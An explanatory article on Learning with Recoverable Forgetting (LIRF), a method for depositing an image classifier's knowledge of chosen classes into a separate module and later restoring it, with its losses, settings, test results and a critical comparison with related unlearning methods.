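# Learning with Recoverable Forgetting (LIRF): removing knowledge from a neural network so that it can be put back

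## What recoverable forgetting is and how it differs from permanent unlearning

Learning with Recoverable Forgetting (LIRF) is a method for removing what an image classifier has learned about chosen classes, storing it in a small separate module, and putting it back later. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2022), a team based mainly at the National University of Singapore and Zhejiang University, introduced it in *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting*, a paper for the European Conference on Computer Vision. This literature uses "knowledge" loosely to mean both the ability to label a picture of a heron correctly and the internal features that make this possible. A network can lose the ability while keeping many of the features.

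LIRF is motivated by disputes over training data. Someone may object, on privacy or copyright grounds, to the use of some of the images a classifier was trained on. The classifier's owner then has to disable what the network learned from those images until the parties settle, and may want to restore it afterwards. Suppose a service identifies 200 species of bird, and the agency that supplied the photographs of 60 of them contests the licence. The owner could retrain on the other 140 species and then, if the dispute is resolved in the owner's favour, retrain on all 200. LIRF is meant to replace the first retraining with a short round of training and make the second unnecessary.

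### Classifiers, distillation and life-long learning

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a list of scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. With logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for $K$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and less than 1%. Many layers of adjustable weights lie between the pixels and the logits, and designers group these layers into blocks. The lower blocks, near the input, respond mostly to edges, colours and textures. The upper blocks, near the output, combine these into parts and whole objects. LIRF changes the lower blocks and keeps the upper blocks fixed.

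Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. A teacher's logits contain more information than its predicted label. The scores above rank dog well ahead of truck, so a student that imitates them learns that cats are more like dogs than like trucks, as well as learning the label "cat". LIRF uses distillation to move knowledge into the separate module, but an outsider can also use it to copy knowledge out of a network that supposedly no longer has it.

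Ye and colleagues present LIRF as a contribution to life-long learning, the study of networks that learn a sequence of tasks, such as new classes arriving in batches. These networks tend to forget earlier tasks quickly as they learn new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and most methods in the field try to prevent it. LIRF belongs to a smaller line of work on deliberately making a network forget some of what it has learned, with the owner choosing what to remove.

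### Permanent unlearning and the retrained reference

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. The usual reason is a removal request under a privacy law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Deleting the data does not fully satisfy such a request, because the model's weights still reflect them.

The plainest remedy is to throw the network away and train a new one on the remaining data. That new network, the retrained reference, cannot contain anything from the deleted data, so researchers use it as the standard for every other method. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for all the training data and $F$ for the part that has to go. The original network is $A(D)$, the retrained reference is $A(D\setminus F)$, and an unlearning procedure $U$ should achieve

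$$U\big(A(D),F\big)\approx A(D\setminus F).$$

Training involves chance, so even two retrained networks differ from each other. The comparison is therefore between typical behaviour rather than individual weights.

The survey *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Nunes and Haller, 2024) divides the methods by how strictly they meet this standard. Exact unlearning relies on retraining, sometimes with a scheme that limits the computation required. One such scheme splits the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so a removal request requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the trained network to come close to the standard.

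Sha and colleagues also divide forgetting by whether it can be reversed. Irrecoverable forgetting deletes the knowledge permanently, while recoverable forgetting, which they also call "archival", sets it aside for later. Reversibility is a separate property from closeness to the retrained reference. A simple way for the owner to get both is to keep a backup of the original network on a disk, run the retrained reference in its place, and swap them when the dispute is over. Any recoverable method has to improve on this arrangement, which still requires the remaining data and the computing time to retrain, and which leaves a complete working classifier for the disputed classes on the disk.

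### The deposit and withdrawal problems

Ye and colleagues divide the training samples into two sets. The deposit set holds the samples whose knowledge must be removed, which in their work are all the images of certain classes. The preservation set holds the rest. They then define two problems.

The deposit problem is to produce two models, a target network and a deposit module, using only the original network and the deposit set. The target network stays in use, and it must give the correct label to images from the preservation set and a wrong label to images from the deposit set. The deposit module must store the knowledge of the deposit set. It is formally defined as a map from an image to internal features rather than to a label, so it does not classify images by itself.

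The withdrawal problem is to build a recover network that correctly labels images from both sets, using only the target network and the deposit module. Neither the original network nor any of the images may be used.

LIRF differs from a backup mainly because of these constraints. Without the preservation set, the owner of the bird classifier cannot build the retrained reference, and has to preserve the network's knowledge of 140 species without using any pictures of them. The method therefore suits an owner who no longer has the old training data. The constraint on withdrawal means the owner can delete the photographs of the other 60 species after deposit and still get those classes back. Ye and colleagues consider the module safer to store than the photographs because it cannot make predictions on its own. It has about a fifth of the original network's parameters.

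Requiring "a wrong class label" is a weak condition if taken literally. A network that swapped the labels for herons and egrets would meet it by mislabelling both species, yet could still tell them apart perfectly. Ye and colleagues' training procedure goes further than their definition by also altering the network's internal features, with the aim of preventing anyone from distilling the deposit classes out of the target network.

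### What LIRF keeps that unlearning discards

| | Permanent unlearning | LIRF |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the removed classes | Discarded | Stored in the deposit module |
| General features learned from the removed data | Should go as well | Should stay in the target network |
| Standard of success | Behaviour like the retrained reference | Wrong labels on the deposit set, correct ones on the preservation set, and correct ones on both after withdrawal |
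| Way back | Train on the data again | Attach the module, with no data and no training |

Ye and colleagues suppose that a network learns two kinds of knowledge from the deposit set. Some is specific to those samples, such as the markings that distinguish one disputed species. The rest is general, such as how feathers look against leaves, and helps with other species too. In their tests, the original network did slightly better on the preservation set than a network trained on that set alone, which suggests that the other classes had helped. LIRF tries to keep the general knowledge, so Ye and colleagues expect the target network to contain more than the retrained reference would, and they do not aim to match that reference.

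Whether this is acceptable depends on the agency's objection. If the agency wants the service to stop identifying its 60 species, a target network that fails on them may be enough. If it objects to any use of its photographs in training, the target network won't satisfy it, because by design part of the network's skill on the other 140 species still comes from those photographs. Ye and colleagues assume that the sample-specific knowledge is the part that matters for privacy. They rely on the training procedure to separate it from general knowledge, and offer no independent measure of where one ends and the other begins.

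The stored module is also a problem when the law requires deletion. Under the GDPR, as Sha and colleagues describe it, a user can ask a provider to remove data, and the provider must comply, including in models trained on that data. An owner who keeps a module built to restore the knowledge has suspended its use without erasing it. LIRF therefore suits a dispute that may end in the owner's favour much better than it suits a final order to delete.

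Withdrawal produces a recover network that only has to label all the classes well. It does not have to match the original network, and Ye and colleagues say that it differs.

### A forerunner without a way back

A year before LIRF, *Learning with Selective Forgetting* (Shibata, Irie and colleagues, 2021) proposed choosing what a life-long learner forgets. It gives the example of a face recognition system at an office entrance, which doesn't need to remember staff who have moved to another department. The paper splits past classes into a preservation set, which the model should label correctly, and a deletion set, which it should label incorrectly. The wording of LIRF's deposit problem follows this closely, but the 2021 paper works under a different constraint, with none of the original images from earlier tasks available once a new task begins.

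Their solution ties each class to a code, a single pattern of random coloured patches. During training, they blend the pattern into copies of that class's images, so the network learns to associate the two. Afterwards they keep only the patterns. When a new task arrives, the network trains on the new images together with the patterns of the classes it should retain. It gets no patterns for the classes it should forget, so catastrophic forgetting removes them.

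On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, they fed the classes to the network in five batches of twenty. Their best variant averaged 75% accuracy on the classes to be kept, while accuracy on the deleted classes fell by 84 percentage points. A well-known method that tries to retain everything averaged 79% on the kept classes, but its accuracy on the deleted classes fell by only 10 points. Their method therefore forgot selectively, with only slightly lower accuracy on the kept classes. It has no step for restoring a deleted class, which LIRF was designed to provide.

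### Where later designs keep the knowledge

Later reversible methods differ from LIRF most clearly in where they keep the knowledge while it is switched off. *Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting* (Zhong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FUSED, a method that leaves the knowledge in the model's original weights. FUSED is designed for federated learning, in which many devices or organisations ("clients") train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. The clients first train briefly, and FUSED measures which layers change most. For those layers it creates adapters, sparse sets of extra weights that are added to the existing ones. The clients then train only the adapters, using only the data that are not being forgotten, until the adapters override the unwanted knowledge. Because the original weights stay frozen, removing the adapters restores the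 original model exactly.

Zhong and colleagues tested FUSED by removing whole classes of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. They used ResNet-18, as LIRF's experiments did. FUSED scored 73% on the remaining classes and 0% on the forgotten ones. Retraining from scratch gave the same scores but took about four times as long. When they removed a client whose labels they had deliberately corrupted, FUSED scored 67% on the remaining data and 5% on the forgotten data, compared with 71% and 4% for retraining.

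LIRF's deposit module holds the removed knowledge, while FUSED's adapters suppress knowledge that is still in the original model. An owner who loses the deposit module can no longer restore the forgotten classes, whereas an owner who loses FUSED's adapters gets the full original model back, including the disputed knowledge. FUSED is therefore safer for someone who mainly fears losing a capability, but clearly worse for someone who has to assure a third party that the deployed weights no longer contain the knowledge.

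*Knowledge Externalization* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) has an aim closer to LIRF's. It works with multimodal language models, which take in images and text and produce text. The method moves knowledge about a concept out of the model's parameters and into a "memory token", a learned piece of input that the user supplies along with the question. The paper reports that the base model loses the target concepts, that the matching token restores them with high fidelity, and that several tokens can be used together, each restoring its own concept.

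According to Papernotes' unsigned summary of *Knowledge Externalization* (2026), each training step runs the same example twice. The run without the token pushes the weights away from the right answer, and the run with it adjusts both the token and the weights so that the answer returns. For one concept, Donald Trump, in the seven-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5, the summary reports scores of 100 out of 100 for both forgetting and recovery. A variant that erased first and tried to restore afterwards scored only 6 for recovery. This difference supports training for recovery during removal rather than after it, as Ye and colleagues also did. But if the weights adapt to the token, the token may be partly a key to knowledge still inside the model, rather than the place where all of it is stored, as the word "externalization" implies. The scores are consistent with either possibility.

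Another approach is to keep the knowledge separate from the start. In *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues confine what a language model learns from particular documents during fine-tuning to small sets of parameters. To forget a document, the operator leaves out its set, and can do so for one query and not the next. An owner in the bird service's position would need to set this up before training on the disputed material, whereas LIRF starts from a network that has already mixed everything together.

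Some researchers would not count all of these designs as unlearning. *KUDA* (2026), a paper on large language models, excludes methods that leave the parameters alone and steer the model through its prompts, input embeddings or output logits, on the grounds that the knowledge remains in the parameters and someone can extract it from the model's intermediate representations. *KUDA* does not list adapters among these methods, but the same objection applies to FUSED, whose original weights remain intact beneath the adapter. The objection does not apply directly to LIRF, which rewrites part of the network, but that rewriting may have changed the target network's answers more thoroughly than the knowledge stored in it.

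## Depositing and withdrawing knowledge, step by step

In LIRF, one round of training on the deposit set produces both the target network and the deposit module. For example, the owner of a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes might deposit aeroplanes, cars and birds, and preserve cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. One picture of a car and one of a cat are enough to illustrate the procedure.

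### Splitting the network

Ye and colleagues cut the original network in two. Write $B_0$ for the lower blocks, which turn a picture $x$ into internal features, and $U$ for the upper blocks and the final classifier layer, which turn those features into logits. The target network starts as a copy of the whole. The owner freezes $U$, so that training cannot alter its weights, and lets only the copied lower blocks $B$ change. The deposit module $M$ is a smaller substitute for $B$ that feeds the same upper blocks. A picture can therefore take three paths:

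$$z_0=U(B_0(x)),\qquad z=U(B(x)),\qquad z_M=U(M(x)).$$

These are the logits of the original network, the target network and the module's branch.

Ye and colleagues cut here because they think the lower layers contain more sample-specific knowledge. They also cite earlier work on life-long learning, which found that upper layers are better to carry over between tasks. By contrast, *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (2025) found that forgetting usually starts with high-level semantics and moves down to low-level features. Three members of the LIRF team also chose a different layout for a related problem, adding classes to a network by copying filters from another one. In *Partial Network Cloning* (2023), Ye, Liu and Wang keep the receiving network's first layers as a shared feature extractor and attach the copied part above them.

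LIRF can work even if the lower blocks hold little knowledge specific to cars. The upper blocks recognise a car from the features that $B_0$ supplies, so they fail if $B$ supplies different features.

### Removing the deposited classes

For every picture in the deposit set, the procedure draws a random label $y_{\text{rand}}$ and minimises the removal loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{kr}=\mathcal{L}_{ce}(z,y_{\text{rand}})-\lambda_{at}\,\mathcal{L}_{at}\big(B(x),B_0(x)\big).$$

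The first term is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the assigned label. If the car picture is randomly assigned the label "frog", training raises the probability of "frog" for that picture. Other car pictures get other labels, so unless the network memorises each picture's label, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the classes.

The second term acts on the internal features. These form a stack of $C$ grids, one for each filter in the last of the lower layers, where a filter is a set of weights that scans the picture for one pattern. Squaring the values and adding them up across the stack gives a single map of where the network responds most strongly. For a car, the map might peak at the wheels. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, used such "attention maps" for distillation, training a student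 to respond in the same places as its teacher. LIRF puts a minus sign in front of the distance, so training drives the target network's map away from the original's. The distance is

$$\mathcal{L}_{at}(F,F')=\left\|f\!\left(\frac{A(F)}{\|A(F)\|_2}\right)-f\!\left(\frac{A(F')}{\|A(F')\|_2}\right)\right\|^2,\qquad A(F)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}F_i^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the $i$-th grid and the squaring is position by position. Dividing each map by its own length means that only the pattern counts, and simply making all the features weaker has no effect. The function $f$ sets values below a threshold $\epsilon$ to zero, which leaves out the regions with little response.

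Both maps have no negative entries and a length of at most 1, so the squared distance between them can never exceed 2. Training can therefore push the maps apart without this term growing large enough to outweigh the others. At the first step, the two sets of lower blocks are identical, so the distance and its gradient are both zero, and training on the random labels has to produce the first change.

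The map also sums over all the filters, so it doesn't show which ones responded. Two sets of lower blocks could produce very different maps and both still separate cars from birds. A large distance between maps is therefore evidence that the features have changed, but they may still contain the information.

### Preserving the other classes without pictures of them

Training on random labels alone would soon damage the network's performance on cats and trucks. The owner has no pictures of either to train on, so LIRF uses the scores that the original network gives the preserved classes on pictures of the deposited ones. In an invented example, the original network gives the car picture logits of 9 for car, 5 for truck, 2 each for ship and aeroplane, and 0 for the rest. The gaps between the logits for truck, ship and cat reflect how the network tells those classes apart.

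A filter $g$ keeps the seven preserved logits and drops the three deposited ones. The preservation loss compares the target network with the original on those seven:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kp}=\mathcal{L}_{kd}\!\left(g\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right),\,g\!\left(\frac{z_0}{T}\right)\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{kd}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The logits are divided by the temperature $T$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the seven logits above give truck 92%, ship 5% and each of the other five less than 1%. At a temperature of 10, truck gets 21%, ship 16% and the other five about 13% each, so all seven scores noticeably affect the comparison. Ye and colleagues raise the temperature because the preserved classes get so little probability on deposit pictures. In the example, the original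 network's ordinary ten-class output gives all seven together about 2%.

An older experiment makes it plausible that pictures of a few classes can carry information about the others. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used only pictures of 7s and 8s to train a student to imitate a teacher that recognised handwritten digits. The student got 47.3% of the test digits wrong. Much of this error came from answering 7 or 8 too often, and lowering the scores of those two classes by a fixed amount reduced the error rate to 13.2%. LIRF's task is easier in one respect, because the target network starts as a copy of its teacher and only has to keep the knowledge it already has.

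Hinton and colleagues also note that the gradients of a distillation loss shrink roughly with the square of the temperature, so they advise multiplying the loss by $T^2$ when combining it with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. Ye and colleagues' formula has no such factor. At a temperature of 10, the gradients would be about a hundred times smaller, and the weight of 10 that they give this loss would still leave them about ten times smaller. Anyone reimplementing LIRF should check whether their version includes the factor, since it considerably changes the balance between removal and preservation.

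The two losses also conflict on the same picture. Training on random labels pushes all ten of the car's logits closer together, while the preservation loss keeps the logit for truck above ship and ship above cat. If the preservation loss has the stronger effect, the target network will tend to label cars as trucks instead of guessing at random, which still meets the minimum requirement that the label be wrong.

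### Building the deposit module

The deposit module starts as a pruned copy of $B_0$. Ye and colleagues take the pruning rule from *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016). The rule ranks the filters in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and deletes those with the lowest sums. Deleting a filter also removes the grid it produced and the weights in the next layer that were applied to that grid.

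Pruning reduces the storage the module needs. Ye and colleagues also expect it to keep only the "activated" filters, so that the module holds the sample-specific knowledge of the deposit set and not everything in the lower blocks. But the ranking depends only on the weights, so pruning would keep the same filters whether the owner deposited cars or cats. Any specialisation has to come from the training that follows. *Partial Network Cloning* instead chooses filters by learning which ones best reproduce the source network's behaviour on the classes it copies.

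Two losses train the module. The partial-transfer loss mirrors the preservation loss, with a filter $\bar g$ that keeps the three deposited logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pt}=\mathcal{L}_{kd}\!\left(\bar g\!\left(\frac{z_M}{T}\right),\,\bar g\!\left(\frac{z_0}{T}\right)\right).$$

For the car picture, it trains the module's branch to reproduce the original's lead of car over aeroplane and of aeroplane over bird. The recovery loss is the cross-entropy between the recover network's logits $\tilde z$ and the true label $y$:

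$$\mathcal{L}_{re}=\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\tilde z,y).$$

For a car image, the recovery loss trains the combined network to score "car" above all nine other classes, including "truck", whose score comes from the target network. LIRF therefore trains for withdrawal during the deposit. As written, the loss also adjusts the target network's lower blocks, since seven of the ten scores in $\tilde z$ come from that network, and it lowers the network's truck score for cars.

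### Withdrawing the knowledge

To withdraw, the owner runs each picture through both branches and adds the filtered outputs:

$$\tilde z=g(z)+\bar g(z_M).$$

Each filter puts zeros in the places it does not select, so the sum is a list of ten logits, seven from the target network and three from the module's branch. The example below, again with invented logits, shows how the two pictures might go through the networks. It omits six classes, which never have the highest score.

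| Picture | Path | Car | Bird | Truck | Cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Original network | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Car |
| Car | Target network | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Truck |
| Car | Module's branch | 10 | 0 | dropped | dropped | none |
| Car | Recover network | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Car |
| Cat | Original network | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | Cat |
| Cat | Target network | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | Cat |
| Cat | Module's branch | 1 | 4 | dropped | dropped | none |
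| Cat | Recover network | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Cat |

Withdrawal attaches the module as a second branch and leaves the target network's weights unchanged. If the dispute reopens, the owner can detach the module and have exactly the same target network as before. However, the module depends on one particular set of upper blocks. If the owner later fine-tunes those blocks, perhaps to add new classes, the module's features may no longer fit them.

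The weak point is the comparison between the branches. The partial-transfer loss depends only on the differences among the three deposited logits, so adding the same amount to all three leaves it unchanged. The recovery loss falls when all three rise together, because every training picture belongs to one of those classes. There are no cat pictures in training to counteract this. If the module's branch gave the cat picture 9 for bird instead of 4, the recover network would classify it as a bird. Hinton and colleagues' student had much the same fault when it predicted 7s and 8s too often. The fault did no visible harm in Ye and colleagues' tests, where the recover network kept its accuracy on the preserved classes, but anyone applying the method to other data should check for it.

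### Settings

All the losses go into one sum, which Ye and colleagues minimise on the deposit set. They allow the preservation, partial-transfer and recovery losses a separate weight each, but set all three weights to the same value $\lambda$, so the sum is

$$\mathcal{L}_{kr}+\lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{kp}+\mathcal{L}_{pt}+\mathcal{L}_{re}\big).$$

*Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* uses ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced residual networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. In these networks, shortcuts carry the input of each small group of layers past those layers and add it to their output.

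| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Division of the network | Four blocks, with the last two and the classifier layer frozen |
| Share of classes deposited | 30% |
| Pruning rate | 50% of filters |
| Training | 20 passes through the deposit set, by stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 |
| Weight $\lambda$ | 10 |
| Temperature | 10 for CIFAR-10, 20 for CUB200-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species) |
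| Changes to the pictures | Random crops, horizontal flips and rotations |

The paper gives no value for the attention weight $\lambda_{at}$ or the threshold $\epsilon$, so anyone reimplementing the method has to find their own. Fixing the weights of the upper blocks also doesn't fully freeze them, because ResNet-18's normalisation layers keep running averages of the features passing through them, and common software still updates these averages during training. Updating them on deposit pictures alone would gradually change the upper blocks.

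### Choosing the split point and the pruning rate

Ye and colleagues varied the number of blocks below the cut. Moving the cut towards the output leaves more of the network free to change. The target network then does worse on the deposit set, as intended, but the recover network's average accuracy also falls because it inherits less from the original network. Cutting after either the second or third block gave acceptable results, and they chose the second because it makes the module smaller.

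The pruning rate had little effect on how well the target network forgot, but it mattered more for recovery. As the pruning rate increased, the recover network's average accuracy first rose and then fell, with the best results near 50%. *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* attributes the fall to a module too small to store the knowledge, and the rise to the removal of knowledge not specific to the deposit set. Given how the ranking works, the rise may have a simpler cause, such as a smaller module overfitting less to the deposit pictures.

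### How much of the network changes

Ye and colleagues don't say where their four blocks begin and end, but they seem to be ResNet-18's four stages. *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision applications* (2022) gives the number of filters per layer in these stages as 64, 128, 256 and 512. The count below is calculated from those layer sizes, not taken from the LIRF paper, and is for a version with a ten-class output and a small first layer suited to 32×32 pictures.

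| Part | Parameters | Share | During deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,856 | under 0.1% | Changes |
| Stage 1 | 147,968 | 1.3% | Changes |
| Stage 2 | 525,568 | 4.7% | Changes |
| Stage 3 | 2,099,712 | 18.8% | Frozen |
| Stage 4 | 8,393,728 | 75.1% | Frozen |
| Classifier layer | 5,130 | under 0.1% | Frozen |
| Total | 11,173,962 | 100% | |

The total is close to the 11.26 million that *A Cross-Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2022) lists for a ResNet-18 with one extra layer. On this reading, the target and original networks share 10.50 million of their 11.17 million parameters, or about 94%. The upper blocks can still recognise a car when they receive suitable features, and withdrawal depends on this. So the deposit module at least partly gives access to knowledge that stays in the target network, although Ye and colleagues describe it as a container for knowledge taken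 out.

By the same count, the recover network produced by withdrawal needs roughly three-quarters more computation than the original network for 32×32 pictures. Every picture has to pass through the upper blocks twice, which alone adds nearly half of the original's computation, and the module's own layers add the rest.

The count does not fit the paper's statement that the module has 20% of the original network's parameters. That would be about 2.2 million, but the lower blocks hold only 675,392 parameters, or 6%, before pruning, which should make the module smaller still. Li and colleagues explain that the shortcuts in a residual network allow free pruning only in the first layer of each small group, because the group's output has to match what the shortcut carries. The module's final output must also keep its full width to fit the frozen upper blocks. Removing half the filters from just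 those first layers leaves about 343,000 parameters, or 3% of the original network.

Moving the cut one stage later does not produce the 20% figure either, since the same pruning would then leave a module of about 13%. Ye and colleagues leave the details of pruning to their supplement, and the main paper does not explain where the 20% comes from. They may have divided or pruned the network differently, and a different division would also change the 94%. Someone reproducing LIRF should therefore count the parameters in their own module rather than assume 20%.

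## How well deposit and withdrawal worked in tests

In their main test, Ye and colleagues deposited three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and 60 of the 200 bird species in CUB200-2011, which is 30% of the classes in each dataset. The target network lost almost all of its accuracy on the deposited classes but kept its accuracy on the others. After withdrawal, accuracy on the deposited classes was higher than before the deposit.

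| Network | CIFAR-10, deposit set | CIFAR-10, preservation set | Birds, deposit set | Birds, preservation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.60% | 93.77% | 48.60% | 50.33% |
| Target network | 15.00% | 93.41% | 1.18% | 51.64% |
| Recover network | 97.92% | 94.56% | 55.89% | 53.21% |
| Separate network trained on that set alone | 96.61% | 92.92% | 52.73% | 48.15% |

On the deposited classes, the target network still does slightly better than random guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on the birds. It gets about 450 of CIFAR-10's 3,000 test pictures of those classes right, compared with about 300 from guessing. A retrained reference would get none right, because it would have no outputs for those classes.

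The result for the preservation set is more impressive. After 20 passes of training without any pictures of the seven preserved CIFAR-10 classes, the target network lost only 0.36 points on them. On the birds, it gained 1.31 points.

Ye and colleagues also plotted the networks' final-layer features using t-SNE, which places pictures with similar features close together on a flat map. In the target network, the preserved classes stayed in distinct clusters, but the deposited ones did not. In the recover network, all ten classes formed clusters again. These features come from the end of the frozen upper blocks, so the plot doesn't show what information the lower layers still contain.

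The deposited classes were the first 30% according to the paper's text, but a random 30% according to a table caption. The paper reports results for one choice of classes per dataset and gives no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### The harmonic-mean score

To rate a deposit with one number, Ye and colleagues use a score from *Learning with Selective Forgetting*. It is the harmonic mean of $P$, the target network's accuracy on the preservation set, and $F$, the number of points by which accuracy on the deposit set fell:

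$$H=\frac{2PF}{P+F}.$$

On CIFAR-10, $P$ is 93.41 and $F$ is $94.60-15.00=79.60$, so

$$H=\frac{2\times 93.41\times 79.60}{93.41+79.60}=85.95.$$

A harmonic mean is pulled towards the smaller of its two numbers. A network that forgets either nothing or everything scores 0.

The birds' score of 49.44 is much lower than CIFAR-10's because the original network recognised only 48.60% of the deposited birds, so $F$ could not exceed 48.60. If the target network had got every deposited bird wrong, the score would have been 50.07. The equivalent maximum for CIFAR-10 is 94.00, and the birds' score came closer to its maximum than CIFAR-10's did. The score is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same data with similar original networks, but misleading across datasets. It also does not measure withdrawal.

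### Why the recover network beat the original

On the deposited classes, the recover network beat the original by 3.32 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.29 points on the birds. Ye and colleagues credit knowledge transfer, in which the upper blocks pass to the new network whole and distillation adds the original network's knowledge of the selected classes.

Extra training is a simpler explanation. During deposit, the module goes through the labelled deposit pictures another 20 times, and the recovery loss trains the combined network to label them correctly. The recover network also has more parameters than the original because it has a second branch. Separating these effects would require giving the original network 20 more passes and comparing the results. The paper reports no such control, and its main text doesn't give the original network's training length.

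Withdrawal raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on the preserved classes from 93.41% to 94.56%. The way withdrawal combines the two branches explains this gain better than additional passes over deposit pictures do. The recover network takes its seven preserved scores unchanged from the target network, so it ranks those seven classes in the same order. The module replaces the three deposited scores, so the recover network can only improve on pictures that the target network had wrongly given one of those three labels. At least 1.15% of the preserved pictures must have been errors of this kind.

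The owner could therefore get at least 94.56% on the preserved classes without the module by ignoring the target network's outputs for the three deposited classes, so the improvement on the preserved classes is not evidence that the module added knowledge about them.

### What each part of the training contributes

Ye and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-10, adding the parts of the method one after another.

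| Training | Target, deposit set | Target, preservation set | Recover, deposit set | Recover, preservation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels and preservation loss | 15.55% | 93.38% | not given | not given |
| Plus partial-transfer and recovery losses | 14.81% | 93.25% | 97.03% | 94.26% |
| Plus attention term | 15.29% | 93.25% | 97.07% | 94.33% |
| Plus pruning (full method) | 14.15% | 93.42% | 97.67% | 94.55% |
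| Full method as reported in the main test | 15.00% | 93.41% | 97.92% | 94.56% |

The last two rows appear to describe the same configuration, yet their deposit accuracy on the target network differs by 0.85 points. Adding the attention term changed that accuracy by 0.48 points, and adding the partial-transfer and recovery losses changed it by 0.74, so neither effect can be distinguished from the variation between runs. The evidence for pruning is slightly stronger, because it raised the recover network's deposit accuracy by 0.60 points, while the two versions of the full method differed by 0.25. Ye and colleagues accept that the attention term barely affects accuracy and justify it as a defence against distillation.

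The most surprising claim in the paper is that a network can keep seven classes without pictures of them. Unfortunately, the ablation never removes the preservation loss, so the table doesn't show how much this loss helps the network keep those classes. The frozen upper blocks and the short training may account for much of the retention. The table also doesn't separate the effect of the partial-transfer loss from that of the recovery loss.

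Ye and colleagues also compared LIRF with ordinary incremental learning. They trained a network from scratch on the preserved classes, then trained it on the other three, using distillation to limit forgetting. It reached 98.37% on the three added classes but only 90.87% on the seven older ones, an average of 93.12%. LIRF averaged 95.49% in the same table. This is probably the most useful comparison in the paper for an owner who wants to restore classes, since LIRF did better overall and needed no pictures for withdrawal.

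### The comparison on CIFAR-100

Ye and colleagues also compared LIRF with life-long learning methods on CIFAR-100, with the classes divided into tasks. The strongest of these was the method from *Learning with Selective Forgetting*, which ties each class to a pattern of coloured patches. That paper tested two variants, which use different older techniques to protect important weights. Ye and colleagues list only the weaker one. The table gives harmonic-mean scores for both variants.

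| Division of the 100 classes | LIRF | Selective forgetting, weaker variant | Selective forgetting, stronger variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks of 50 | 77.69 | 70.08 | 74.02 |
| 5 tasks of 20 | 73.08 | 73.21 | 79.60 |
| 10 tasks of 10 | 79.48 (headed "20 tasks of 5") | 71.63 | 76.01 |

LIRF clearly beats the weaker variant in two of three comparisons and practically ties in the third. It beats the stronger variant twice, by about 3.5 points each time, and loses once by 6.5 points. In that loss, LIRF was more accurate on the preserved classes (78.24% against 75.33%) but forgot less, as its accuracy on the deposited classes dropped by 68.56 points, against 84.37 for the variant.

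The scores for the competing methods match those in the 2021 paper to the second decimal, so Ye and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of running the methods again. This makes the comparison in the last row unclear, because the 2021 paper reports those scores for ten tasks of ten classes, while the LIRF paper labels them as twenty tasks of five. Either the label is wrong or LIRF was tested on a different split of the classes from the other methods.

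A bigger problem is that the methods were trained and tested differently. The competing methods learned the tasks in sequence, with 200 passes through each, and had no pictures from earlier tasks once a new one began. LIRF's original network learned all 100 classes together. Ye and colleagues then deposited the classes in groups and withdrew one group at each step. LIRF therefore avoided most of the catastrophic forgetting that lowers the competing methods' accuracy on preserved classes, and it could use pictures of the classes it was removing. Having a separate output layer for each task may have helped the competing methods, because in a 20-class task the network chose among 20 labels instead of 100. Ye and colleagues don't say whether LIRF's choices were limited in the same way. The table is reasonable evidence that LIRF still works with 100 classes, but it doesn't show which method is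 better.

### Later tests on face recognition

LIRF did much worse when other researchers used it as a baseline. In *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Face Transformer that identifies 100 people. A transformer divides a picture into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's features using those of the other patches, so its structure is quite different from ResNet-18's. Another baseline was SCRUB, an unlearning method that uses distillation to keep the network's outputs close to the original's on the data to be retained and push them away on the data to be forgotten.

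| People to forget | Their accuracy before | After LIRF | After SCRUB | Others' accuracy before | After LIRF | After SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.88% | 55.13% | 0.00% | 73.85% | 67.67% | 64.94% |
| 10 | 72.74% | 56.26% | 0.00% | 73.81% | 65.83% | 64.31% |
| 50 | 74.88% | 35.62% | 0.00% | 72.45% | 58.95% | 58.71% |
| 90 | 73.86% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 72.32% | 44.29% | 9.04% |

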